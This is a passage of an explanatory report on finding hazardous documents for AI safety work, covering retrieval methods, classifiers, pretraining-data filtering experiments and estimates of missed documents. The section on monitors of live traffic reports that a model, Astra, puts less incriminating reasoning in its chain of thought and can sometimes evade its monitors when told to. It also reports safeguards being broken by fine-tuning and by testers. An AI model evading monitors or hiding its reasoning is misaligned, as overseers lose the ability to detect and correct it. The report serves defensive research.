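A Latin benchmark points the other way. In *Loci Similes*, Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 places where later authors quote or allude to earlier ones, nearly all documented by scholars. For each later passage, they searched 90,546 passages from classical writers and measured the share of its known sources that the search found. The table compares BM25, applied to dictionary forms of words, with BGE-M3, one of the better embedding models they trained for the task.

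| Results examined | Quotations: BM25 | Quotations: BGE-M3 | Allusions: BM25 | Allusions: BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| 100 | 78% | 64% | 29% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 78% | 58% | 44% |

Embeddings did not outperform word matching on allusions, even though allusions share few words with their sources. Schelb and colleagues suggest that a single embedding for a whole passage can obscure a short allusion, such as two words of Socrates at the start of a discussion of style. The benchmark also somewhat favours word matching, because allusions still share 1.65 dictionary forms with their sources on average, and 275 of the 1,490 references were found by a word-matching search.

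Even the better method left 42% of allusions outside its top 1,000 results, which made up just over 1% of the collection. The same share of a 400-million-document corpus would be 4.4 million results per query.

The most relevant evidence for hazardous biology is probably from BEIR, a 2021 benchmark with 18 collections on different subjects. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that embedding models did better than BM25 on collections similar to their training data. They did worse on collections whose terminology differed from what they had learned, including BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Newer models were trained on far more text, so the gap may now be smaller. A developer would still do well to test an embedding model on labelled papers before relying on it.

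Logs pose another problem because investigators often want transcripts in which a model did the same kind of thing to different objects. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) tested this kind of search on records of agents' actions and on mathematics problems. When the correct records did not mention the query's objects, embedding search found them less often than chance. In mathematics, it never ranked a heavily disguised match first, though the match appeared further down the list. By analogy, an embedding search for a transcript about mending a teapot may rank one about washing a teapot above one about mending a cup.

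### How many result sets can an embedding produce?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on what any embedding of a given length can do. Take n documents, and suppose that for every possible choice of k of them, some query should rank exactly those k at the top, with scores at least 2γ higher than all the others. Let d be the number of numbers in each embedding. Then

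C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof treats each query as a point at distance 1 from the origin:

1. Two queries with different top-k sets must be at least 2γ apart, or their scores would be too similar to separate the two sets.
2. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap.
3. All the balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)^d times that of a small one. There can be no more queries than that, and each of the C(n, k) sets needs its own query.

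With a gap of 0.2, each embedding needs at least 5,217 numbers to produce every set of 1,000 documents from 100 million. For sets of 40,000 from 400 million, the same formula gives a minimum of about 170,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and those for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000.

However, someone looking for hazardous documents needs only one set, and a single number per document is enough to separate that set from the rest if the number is a good hazard score. The theorem shows that no general-purpose embedding of practical length can suit every definition of relevance, but not that an embedding search for a particular hazard must fail. Failure is more likely when the hazard is defined by its use, because that definition can group pages on lacquers, drying times and clamps that have little else in common.

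Weller and colleagues also adjusted the numbers in the embeddings directly to fit the test, with no language model involved, which is easier than any real task. Even so, the embeddings needed more than 18 numbers each to produce every pair from 100 documents, while the theorem's minimum is four. A curve fitted to these small experiments, and extrapolated far beyond them, suggests that embeddings of 1,024 numbers could produce every pair from about 4 million documents, and embeddings of 4,096 every pair from about 250 million.

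The researchers then built a test called LIMIT from sentences such as "Jon likes apples" and questions such as "Who likes apples?". *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) describes the correct answers as all 1,035 possible pairs of 46 documents. Weller and colleagues report that even the best embedding models fail the test, although the questions are easy and the documents that answer the example question contain the word "apples".

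*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) confirms the difficulty. It compared an embedding model with a language model of the same size that reads the whole collection before answering. On a million-token version of LIMIT, the embedding model put a correct document first for 2.9% of questions and the language model for 13.5%, both too low to rely on.

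They also found that enlarging the collection is enough to make embedding search less accurate. On a set of web questions, the embedding model ranked the right document first 95.5% of the time among 500 documents, 38.5% among 5,000 and 20.2% among 10,000. They had filled the collection with documents that were hard to tell from the right ones, so accuracy would probably fall more slowly in an ordinary corpus. But for almost any query, a corpus of 400 million documents will contain many wrong documents that closely resemble the right ones.

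One way around the limit is to store an embedding for each word or token instead of one for the whole document. The program matches each part of the query with the most similar part of the document and adds up the scores. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, prove that for some patterns of relevance, single embeddings need exponentially many numbers while these multi-vector embeddings need only polynomially many. On their own benchmark, training improved multi-vector models substantially and single-embedding models only slightly. They designed the benchmark around the cases in their proof, so the results reveal little about how common such patterns are. Multi-vector embeddings also take more storage, which grows with the length of each document.

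### More queries and combined rankings

Several queries find more instances than a single query does. If there are 40,000 instances and each query returns 1,000 results, 40 queries could find them all only if every result were correct and no two lists overlapped. Real lists overlap heavily, because the most obvious instances rank high for many queries.

Query expansion adds related words to a query. A searcher might add "repair", "tea-pot" and "Teekanne" by hand, or read the first results to find more words. Pages on mending pottery with lacquer often use the Japanese word "kintsugi", and a search for that word will find pages that never mention mending. Each added word also brings in new false alarms. In active learning, reviewers label documents instead of adding words, and a model trained on those labels selects what they review next.

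Expanding the documents can also help. Zouak and colleagues had a language model write a short prose explanation of every verse and searched the explanations instead. For the abstract descriptions, the success rate rose from 39% to 76% with BM25 and from 75% to 93% with the large embedding model. For the other collection, where many queries quoted the poems, BM25's success rate fell from 75% to 36% because the explanations had replaced the words that people remembered. A searcher can avoid this loss by keeping both the original verses and the explanations.

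Rank fusion merges the results of different methods. The usual formula, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the methods' scores and uses only an item's position in each list:

fused score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

An item that comes 10th in one list and 20th in another scores 1/70 + 1/80 = 0.027. An item that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61 = 0.016, so it ranks lower. Fusion thus favours items that both methods find, although people often add a second method to catch what the first one misses.

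In the poetry results, fusing BM25 with the large embedding model raised the success rate from 72% to 84% on the collection with quotations. On the collection with abstract descriptions, it lowered the rate from 75% to 62%, because BM25's poor results pushed the right poems out of the first five places.

Someone who needs every instance can keep all the items from both lists instead of only the top of the fused one. The combined list contains every instance that appears in either list, so adding a method cannot lower recall. But it can nearly double the number of items to check, and each list is still limited to k items.

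### Search by AI agents

An AI agent can choose its own queries, read the results and try again. It might search for "teapot", come across "kintsugi" and search for that next. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 116 questions about long chat histories. Some agents searched with grep, a standard command that finds text matching a pattern, and others with embeddings. The study covered ten combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it.

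When the results went straight into the model's context, grep led to more correct answers than embeddings in all ten combinations, by 2 to 23 percentage points. When the software saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, embeddings did better in five of the ten. With the same grep search, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93% to 55% when the results were in a file instead of the context. How an agent receives results can therefore affect accuracy more than the choice of search method.

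The comparison between grep and embedding search is imperfect. In one of the software packages, every agent received 15 results from an embedding search before it started, including the agents that could otherwise use only grep. The paper's two experiments also produced different results for what seems to be the same condition. With Claude Opus 4.6 in that package and the full chat histories, grep scored 93% and embeddings 84% in the first experiment, but grep scored 90% and embeddings 92% in the second. Sen and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also warn that grep has an advantage on questions whose answers are exact dates, numbers or phrases.

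They measured correct answers rather than recall. Many of the questions need only one or two passages from a few dozen conversations, so an agent can stop once it has them. An incident investigator needs the agent to keep searching after the first find, and neither method shows how many relevant transcripts haven't been found. If the agent records its queries, the investigator can see what it tried, and a second agent could use that record to look elsewhere.

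### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

All these searches look for documents that contain the hazardous content. A developer cleaning a corpus cares about what a model learns from it, which may also depend on other documents. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used a method called TrackStar to compare the documents that contain a fact with those that influence what a model learns. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and prompted it to complete sentences such as "Carleton College is located in the following country".

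For each training document, TrackStar calculates how training on it would change the model's parameters. It ranks the documents by how closely that change resembles the one that would make the correct answer more likely. To test a ranking, the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on each of the top ten documents in turn and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

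BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's documents did more to raise the probability of the answer. Many of those documents did not state the fact in full. Some contained names from the fact, and others strengthened the model's priors, such as which answers are common for that kind of question. The documents that most raised the answer's probability and those that stated the fact became more alike as models grew and trained on more text.

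If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, a developer could remove every document that states a fact and still leave some that lead the model to state it. The analogy is uncertain because a model can often guess a college's country from its name, but a laboratory procedure is much harder to guess. An extra training step also shows only how adding a document changes a finished model. Chang and colleagues could not directly test the effect of removing documents before training, because they would have had to retrain the model for each set of documents.

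## Learned classifiers and multi-stage filters

A learned classifier learns from labelled examples, scores every document in the collection, and flags all those above a threshold, however many there are. Searching with a query requires someone to think of the right words and returns only the top k results.

### How a classifier learns a score

The simplest classifiers are bag-of-words models, which ignore the order of the words. Each word has a weight. The program adds up the weights of the words in a document, adds a constant, and converts the total z to a score between 0 and 1:

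score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the weights are 3 for "mend", 2.5 for "lacquer", 2 for "teapot", −2 for "sale" and 0 for every other word, and the constant is −6. "Mend the teapot with lacquer" has a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. "Teapot sale" has a total of −6 and a score of 0.002.

The program learns the weights by correcting its own errors. It starts with every weight at zero, scores a labelled document, and changes the weight of each word in that document by

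change = learning rate × (label − score)

where the label is 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless. If the learning rate is 0.1 and a harmless document scores 0.82, the weight of each of its words falls by 0.082. If the document is hazardous, each weight rises by only 0.018, because the score was already nearly right. After many examples, the highest weights belong to words that are common in hazardous documents and rare in harmless ones. The result resembles a blocklist with a weight for each term, except that some words count against flagging. FastText, a popular program of this type, can also use pairs of neighbouring words, which recovers a little of the word order.

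A fine-tuned transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, uses the whole context. A developer takes a small transformer already trained on a large amount of text, gives it a new final layer that outputs a hazard score, and trains it on the labelled documents. It can learn that "the pot you brew with" is a teapot even if no labelled document uses those words.

A prompted language model needs no further training. The developer writes a definition of the hazard and asks the model whether each document meets it. The developer then needs labelled examples only for testing.

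An activation probe computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Probes suit live traffic because the model computes these numbers anyway. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security software, reports that OpenAI uses classifiers of this kind with GPT-5.6. If the activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it.

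A classifier's scores reflect the mix of examples in its training data, so a score of 0.99 does not mean that a document in the corpus has a 99% chance of being hazardous. If half the training examples were hazardous, 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 that a document is hazardous. In a corpus where one document in 10,000 is hazardous, the same score corresponds to odds of about 1 to 100.

### What each type costs

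A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. The table applies this rule to the corpus from EleutherAI's filtering experiment, which has about 410 million documents averaging 1,220 tokens. The last column compares the compute needed to score the whole corpus with the compute needed to train EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Classifier | Operations per document | Whole corpus, as a share of training compute |
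|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | A few thousand | Negligible |
| Probe on a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 10 million | Negligible if the model is already running, otherwise 22% |
| Fine-tuned transformer with 400 million parameters | 1 trillion | 1.3% |
| Prompted language model with 70 billion parameters | 170 trillion | 220% |

A large prompted model would thus use more than twice as much compute to process the corpus as the developer needs to train on it. The true figure is higher, since the model also has to process the prompt each time. The ratio would be lower for a developer training a much larger model, because the compute needed to process the corpus with the prompted model stays the same. Many developers still want to run a test that uses less compute first, so that the prompted model processes only a small part of the corpus.

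### Two tests in series or in parallel

There are two basic ways to combine tests. In series, the filter flags a document only if both tests flag it. In parallel, it flags a document if either test does. Suppose that each test has a recall of 95% and that their errors are independent, so that one test's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss too. Then

recall in series = 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

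recall in parallel = 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75%

False positive rates combine by the same rules. If each of two tests has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is 0.01% in series and 1.99% in parallel. The next table applies these figures to the earlier example of 40,000 hazardous documents among 400 million.

| | Hazardous documents found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 38,000 | 3,999,600 | 0.9% |
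| Two in series | 36,100 | 39,996 | 47% |
| Two in parallel | 39,900 | 7,959,204 | 0.5% |

Running the two tests in series looks like an excellent trade-off, since it loses 5% of the hits and removes 99% of the false alarms. It also takes less compute, because the second test runs only on the four million documents that the first one flagged. In parallel, both tests have to run on every document, or at least on every document that the other has not flagged.

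Real errors are seldom independent, because some documents are hard for every method. Let m be the share of hazardous documents that both tests miss. With a recall of 95% each,

recall in series = 0.90 + m

recall in parallel = 1 − m

If two tests each have a recall of 95% and their misses are independent, the share of hazardous documents that both miss, m, is 0.0025, but m can be anything from 0 to 0.05. Suppose that 90% of the hazardous documents use familiar wording and both tests find them all. The other 10% are paraphrases, and each test independently finds a random half of them. Each test still has a recall of 95%, but m is now 0.025. Recall is 92.5% in series and 97.5% in parallel, so the parallel filter misses ten times as many documents as it would if all misses were independent.

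When tests run in series, shared errors raise recall but can greatly reduce precision. Suppose 2% of harmless documents are about pottery, and each test wrongly flags a random half of these and no other harmless documents. Each test still has a false positive rate of 1%, but the two in series have a rate of 0.5%, not the 0.01% they would have if their errors were independent. This produces two million false alarms instead of 40,000, and a precision of about 2%.

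Tests make the same errors most often when they were built from the same source, such as the same labelled papers or the same language model. Adding a classifier to a word list may help very little if the classifier was trained on documents containing the listed words. Developers can measure the overlap by running both tests on the same labelled documents and counting the hazardous ones that both miss.

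### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then trained models on the filtered data.

| Method | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity match | Measures how densely a document uses names from a list | Lowest |
| FastText | Learns from words and pairs of words | Orders of magnitude below the small language model |
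| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | Well below Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted classifier, two versions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies one of two written sets of rules | High |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in hazardous text predicts the document much better than the ordinary model does | High |

They measured F1 on their synthetic documents for every method except the named-entity match, which was meant to catch only some hazards. The best prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they based the filter on the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried running that classifier in parallel with the named-entity match, and in a two-step version with the prompted classifier.

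For each filter, Chen and colleagues trained two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Then they tested both models on the WMDP questions.

The fine-tuned classifier alone did as well as any combination. At one threshold, filtering with it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, which puts the reduction between about 28% and 39%. Accuracy on ordinary biology and chemistry questions, which a filter that is too broad would be most likely to reduce, did not fall significantly. Neither did the scores for prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge.

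That is a modest success, because two-thirds of the margin remained after filtering and the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. The result is for a single threshold, and if the researchers chose it after seeing the scores, the result probably overstates the method's effectiveness slightly. They read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision but not of recall.

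Adding the named-entity match brought no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents containing the listed names. If so, the two tests overlapped heavily, which would explain why combining them did not bring the gain expected from independent tests.

The two-step filter gave no benefit, although it used the classifier with the highest F1. Some loss of recall was expected from a series filter, but not the loss of the whole benefit. The slight increase in the WMDP score may be noise, or may come from the documents that replaced the removed ones.

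Besides the difference between real and synthetic documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn unstated distinctions from examples. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and both could be true. But it is a good reason not to choose a filter based on a 0.02 difference in F1 on synthetic documents.

### How EleutherAI built its filter

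EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filter uses a blocklist and a classifier in series. To build the blocklist, the researchers ran Llama 3.3 70B on 15,231 papers from the WMDP team's hazardous set to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. They then used the model again to keep only the terms that indicated biological risk on their own. Finally, they removed terms with less than 40% of their occurrences in hazardous papers, which left about 6,000.

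The 40% rule is less strict than it sounds. The WMDP team supplied 2.7 general biology papers for every hazardous one, so a term that only just passes is about 1.8 times as common in the hazardous papers as in the general ones. The list includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics", which separate biology from other subjects very well but are rather poor at separating hazardous biology from the rest of biology.

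The paper gives two versions of the rule for flagging a document. In most places, including an appendix, documents with "two or more" listed terms go to the classifier. But one sentence says that documents pass if they do not contain "more than two", which would let through a document with exactly two terms. That wording is probably a slip, since EleutherAI's summary of the work also says "two or more". Anyone reproducing the filter should check the published code, because many documents may contain exactly two terms.

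The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus, or about 35 million. It flagged 9.36% of those in the annealing data, a final 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific and instructional text.

The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a transformer with about 400 million parameters. EleutherAI fine-tuned it on 198,184 documents, a third of them hazardous. The training documents were the WMDP papers, rewritten versions of them, papers on other subjects, and the web pages that Llama had labelled. ModernBERT reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so the program cuts longer documents into pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold, however harmless the rest is.

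EleutherAI set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the annealing data. It says it preferred to filter too much rather than too little. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2% of the annealing data and just under 1% of the main corpus.

### The filter's precision in the corpus

EleutherAI publishes precision and recall for the blocklist but not for ModernBERT, so outsiders cannot calculate the complete filter's recall. On the test documents, it can be at most the blocklist's 98%, because adding ModernBERT can only lower recall.

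The blocklist's precision of 44% to 58% comes from test sets with a much higher share of hazardous documents than the web has. The larger set had 10,809 hazardous documents and 19,521 harmless ones. A recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on that set imply about 13,500 false alarms, so the blocklist flagged 69% of the harmless documents. In the corpus, it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. The rates differ because many of the harmless test documents were biology papers or pages that the blocklist had already flagged.

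Llama labeled as hazardous 8,538 of the roughly 75,000 sampled web documents that the blocklist had flagged. If the sample was representative and its labels were correct, the blocklist's precision on the web was about 11%, and the documents it correctly flagged made up roughly 1% of the corpus, or four million documents. ModernBERT with a threshold of 0.5 removed about the same number, though not necessarily the same ones.

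Llama labeled only flagged documents, so its labels don't cover hazardous web pages with fewer than two listed terms. A forum post that explains a technique in everyday words might well contain no listed term.

The blocklist and ModernBERT also both trace back to Llama and the WMDP papers, so they probably miss some of the same hazardous documents. In a series filter, this does little further harm to recall, but it limits how much ModernBERT would find if it checked the documents the blocklist didn't flag.

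### What the filter cost

Building and running the complete filter took 0.83% of the compute for training one model, or 0.61% if ModernBERT checked only the annealing data. Llama used half of the 0.83% to write and rewrite examples, and another sixth to produce labels. Running ModernBERT on the flagged documents used less than a third. The filtering run took EleutherAI about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

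Assuming two operations per parameter, running ModernBERT on every document would have raised the total from about 0.8% to about 1.9% of training compute. That increase is small for a developer who cares about recall, since the classifier could then catch documents with no listed terms. The blocklist matters more when the second test needs more compute. If Llama 3.3 70B replaced ModernBERT, running it on only the flagged 8.42% of documents would still take at least a fifth as much compute as training.

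### What the filtered models learned

EleutherAI trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. For the filtered models, it repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the amount of training text equal. The "strong" filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged. The "weak" filter did the same in the main corpus, but in the annealing data it removed a flagged document only if ModernBERT flagged it too, which reduced the share removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

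The table shows these two filters and two more combinations. In the multiple-choice test, the model saw all four answers. In the separate-answer test, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Filter for main corpus | Filter for annealing data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, separate answers | Average of four general tests |
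|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and ModernBERT (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and ModernBERT | Blocklist and ModernBERT | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and ModernBERT | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters brought the separate-answer score down to about chance. They removed between a third and half of the model's margin over guessing on the multiple-choice test, where the answer options may still give clues. The differences between the filters are too small to rank them, because with 868 multiple-choice questions each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone.

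The general scores hardly changed, although the strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 1.7 points. EleutherAI also trained a model with the ModernBERT threshold at 0.5 but reports no scores for it. Those scores would help show whether removing 1% of the corpus works as well as removing 8%. If it does, most of the deleted documents didn't need to be removed.

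A filtered model might also score poorly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the baseline and a filtered model further on 98,764 such questions about other subjects. Both improved by about two points on WMDP-Bio, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

### Fine-tuning and knowledge in the prompt

Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, so EleutherAI tried to teach the filtered models the hazardous knowledge they had missed. The researchers trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the WMDP team's hazardous papers. All the models improved, but the filtered ones stayed below the unfiltered baseline. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Circuit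 breaking soon failed under the same training. It failed even when the researchers used harmless Wikipedia articles instead, while training on those articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

This resistance is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, which mostly failed within several hundred steps, but it is limited in absolute terms. One run took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training the original model. EleutherAI, which calls its models resistant to tampering rather than robust against it, acknowledges that someone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more, but argues that good hazardous text would be harder to obtain than computing power.

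Filtering did not help when the knowledge was in the prompt. On 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated from the abstracts of hazardous papers, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts but close to the unfiltered baseline when given the right one. Circuit breaking reduced the scores with abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

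The open-book test is generous to the models, since it gave each one exactly the right passage to read. But many current systems can search the web, and even a perfect search of the training corpus would not stop them from looking up facts they never learned.

Filtering may also work less well for behaviour than for facts. EleutherAI discusses two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. It tentatively suggests that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a model can become rude or compliant without learning any particular fact. If so, high-recall filtering is better at keeping a model from learning hazardous instructions than at preventing a hazardous disposition.

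### Monitors on live traffic

Companies that run models on their own servers can also check inputs and outputs. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, describes a two-stage check. A fast classifier decides whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether the content falls into a prohibited category. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

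| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Anything about biology | Dangerous help with biology |
| Test set | Content resembling real traffic | Deliberately difficult cases |
| Source of labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls, which gives 80%, doesn't give the recall of the whole system because they were measured on different test sets. The reasoning monitor's test included borderline cases and successful attacks that an earlier version had missed, so its recall on typical dangerous requests is probably higher than 83.8%. The topic classifier's 96% is its recall on all biology, most of it harmless. A detailed request for dangerous help may be easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about a cold, or harder if the user has disguised it.

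The precision figures transfer even less well to ordinary traffic, which contains a much smaller share of dangerous content than a set of difficult cases does. OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to give at least 95% recall, and accepts that the system will sometimes block harmless uses.

Later cards describe more monitoring but are less useful for judging recall. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, extends the two-test design to cybersecurity. It reports the results of attempts to break the safeguards, but not the monitor's recall or precision. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

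The same card says the final version blocked all verified high-severity attacks from its other test campaigns. The developers had seen those attacks and could adjust the system until it stopped them, so the result doesn't measure recall on new attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model on difficult conversations with its monitors switched off, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misalignment (actions its developers did not intend).

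Half as many flags means half as much misbehaviour only if the monitor's recall and false alarms stayed the same. According to OpenAI, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Astra could also sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Some of the fall in flags may therefore reflect lower recall. Astra also did better in other alignment tests, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

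### When real data differ from test data

The main objection to all these figures is that they measure a classifier's recall on its test set, which can differ from its recall on the corpus. Suppose a teapot-mending classifier is tested only on magazine articles and finds 95% of the hazardous ones. In the corpus, 60% of the hazardous documents are magazine articles and 40% are forum posts, of which it finds half. Its recall there is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. Adding more magazine articles to the test set would make the 95% estimate more exact but no closer to 77%.

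Anthropic's prompted classifier and EleutherAI's blocklist both seem to have done much worse on real data than in testing.

Developers usually respond by labeling a sample of the real data, adding it to the test set, and retraining, as EleutherAI did with the 75,000 web pages. This approach suits a corpus because the corpus does not change while the developer studies it. The labeled sample can come from the same collection that the filter will search, and one or two rounds may be enough.

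However, relabelling corrects precision much more easily than recall. Flagged documents are easy to sample, and labelling a few hundred shows how many are false alarms. Missed documents are hard to find because they are scattered among hundreds of millions of harmless ones. If the new labels come only from flagged documents, as EleutherAI's did, retraining teaches the classifier to raise fewer false alarms but gives it no examples of the hazardous documents the blocklist missed.

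Live traffic is harder still, because it keeps changing and some users try to get past the monitor. OpenAI added attacks that an earlier monitor had missed to the test set for the next one. This is sensible, but the set can contain only attacks that somebody noticed. A developer also has to keep some of these examples out of the training data, or the next test will measure memorization.

Both filtering experiments tested a trained model, which avoids some of these problems because it measures what the model learned from the real corpus, including any documents the filter missed. But EleutherAI's blocklist, most of its labels and its final test all came from the WMDP project. The filtered models' low scores are therefore strong evidence that the filter works for the hazards WMDP covers, but much weaker evidence that it works for hazards WMDP left out, because the filter had no examples of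 them and the test had no questions about them.

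## Estimating what a search missed

A classifier's recall on a test set may not hold in the real collection, so estimating what a search missed requires looking among the items it did not flag. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, did this with documents from a large corporate lawsuit and found that the lawyers had badly overestimated how many of the relevant documents their search had retrieved.

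Just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, were stored in STAIRS, an IBM program that searched for words and combinations of words. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into queries. The lawyers rated the documents that came back and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer declared in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

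Blair and Maron then picked parts of the remaining collection where they expected more relevant documents and drew random samples from them. The lawyers rated these samples without knowing that they came from outside the search results. Across the 40 requests scored, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The recall figure is an upper limit, because Blair and Maron counted only the misses in the parts they sampled. They did not sample the whole remaining collection, because less than 2% of the collection was relevant to most requests and a sample of manageable size would have contained too few relevant documents. Even so, the experiment took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

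The lawyers saw only the documents the search returned. About four in five of those were relevant, but that proportion doesn't measure how many relevant documents the search missed.

Recall was low because the searchers could not foresee the words that other people had used. For one request about an accident, people who were critical of it wrote "accident", those who might be to blame wrote "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", and some letters mentioned only "the subject of your last letter". In another case, Blair and Maron found that documents also called "trap correction" the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They gave up after more than 40 hours of searching, with no reason to think they had found every name.

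### Sampling the unflagged items

Elusion is the share of true instances among the items that the search did not flag. To estimate it, the searcher labels a random sample of those items. If the search found H true instances and left U items unflagged, and elusion is e, then

recall = H / (H + e × U)

The estimate is sound no matter why the search missed instances, as long as the sample is random and the labels are right. But it needs a very large sample when instances are rare.

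In the first section's worked example, the search found 38,000 of 40,000 hazardous documents and left about 396 million documents unflagged. Suppose the searcher labels 3,000 of the unflagged documents and finds none that are hazardous. If elusion is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)^3,000, which falls below 5% once e exceeds about 0.1%. The searcher can therefore be 95% confident that elusion is at most 0.1%. By the rule of three, a sample of n documents with no hazardous ones gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

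An elusion of 0.1% among 396 million documents would mean 396,000 misses, about ten times the 40,000 instances that the example assumes to exist. With 38,000 hits, the sample shows only that recall is at least about 9%.

To guarantee 90% recall, the searcher has to show that the search missed no more than 4,000 documents, or one in every 99,000 unflagged documents. By the rule of three, this requires a sample of 297,000 unflagged documents with no hazardous content in any of them. At a minute each, labelling them would take about two and a half person-years, and an expert would have to reread every document marked as hazardous to remove false labels.

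A good search would still usually fail this test. The search in the example has a true recall of 95% and 2,000 misses. A sample of 297,000 would contain 1.5 of those misses on average, and would contain none only 22% of the time. For such a search to pass about four times in five, the searcher would need to take a sample of about two million and allow up to 12 misses.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

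Misses are often concentrated just below the threshold. Stratified sampling exploits this by dividing the unflagged items into bands by score and sampling some bands more heavily than others. Each instance found in a band is then weighted by the number of items in the band divided by the number sampled.

Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 misses are among the four million documents just below the threshold, and the searcher labels 50,000 documents from each band.

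| Band | Documents | Expected instances in the sample | Estimated misses | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 4 million | 20 | 1,600 | about 2,300 |
| All lower scores | 392 million | Almost certainly 0 | 0 | about 23,500 |

The best estimate of recall is 96%, which is close to the truth. A simple random sample of 100,000 would most likely have contained no instances, giving an estimate of 100%. But the stratified sample gives a weaker guarantee, because half of the labels went to 1% of the documents, which left fewer to rule out misses in the rest. At the upper limits for misses, recall could be as low as 60%, compared with 76% for a simple random sample of the same size with no instances. If one instance turned up in the lower band, it would add 7,840 misses to the estimate.

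Blair and Maron in effect sampled only the upper bands, so they had a good count of the misses there but no information about the other bands.

### Comparing two searches

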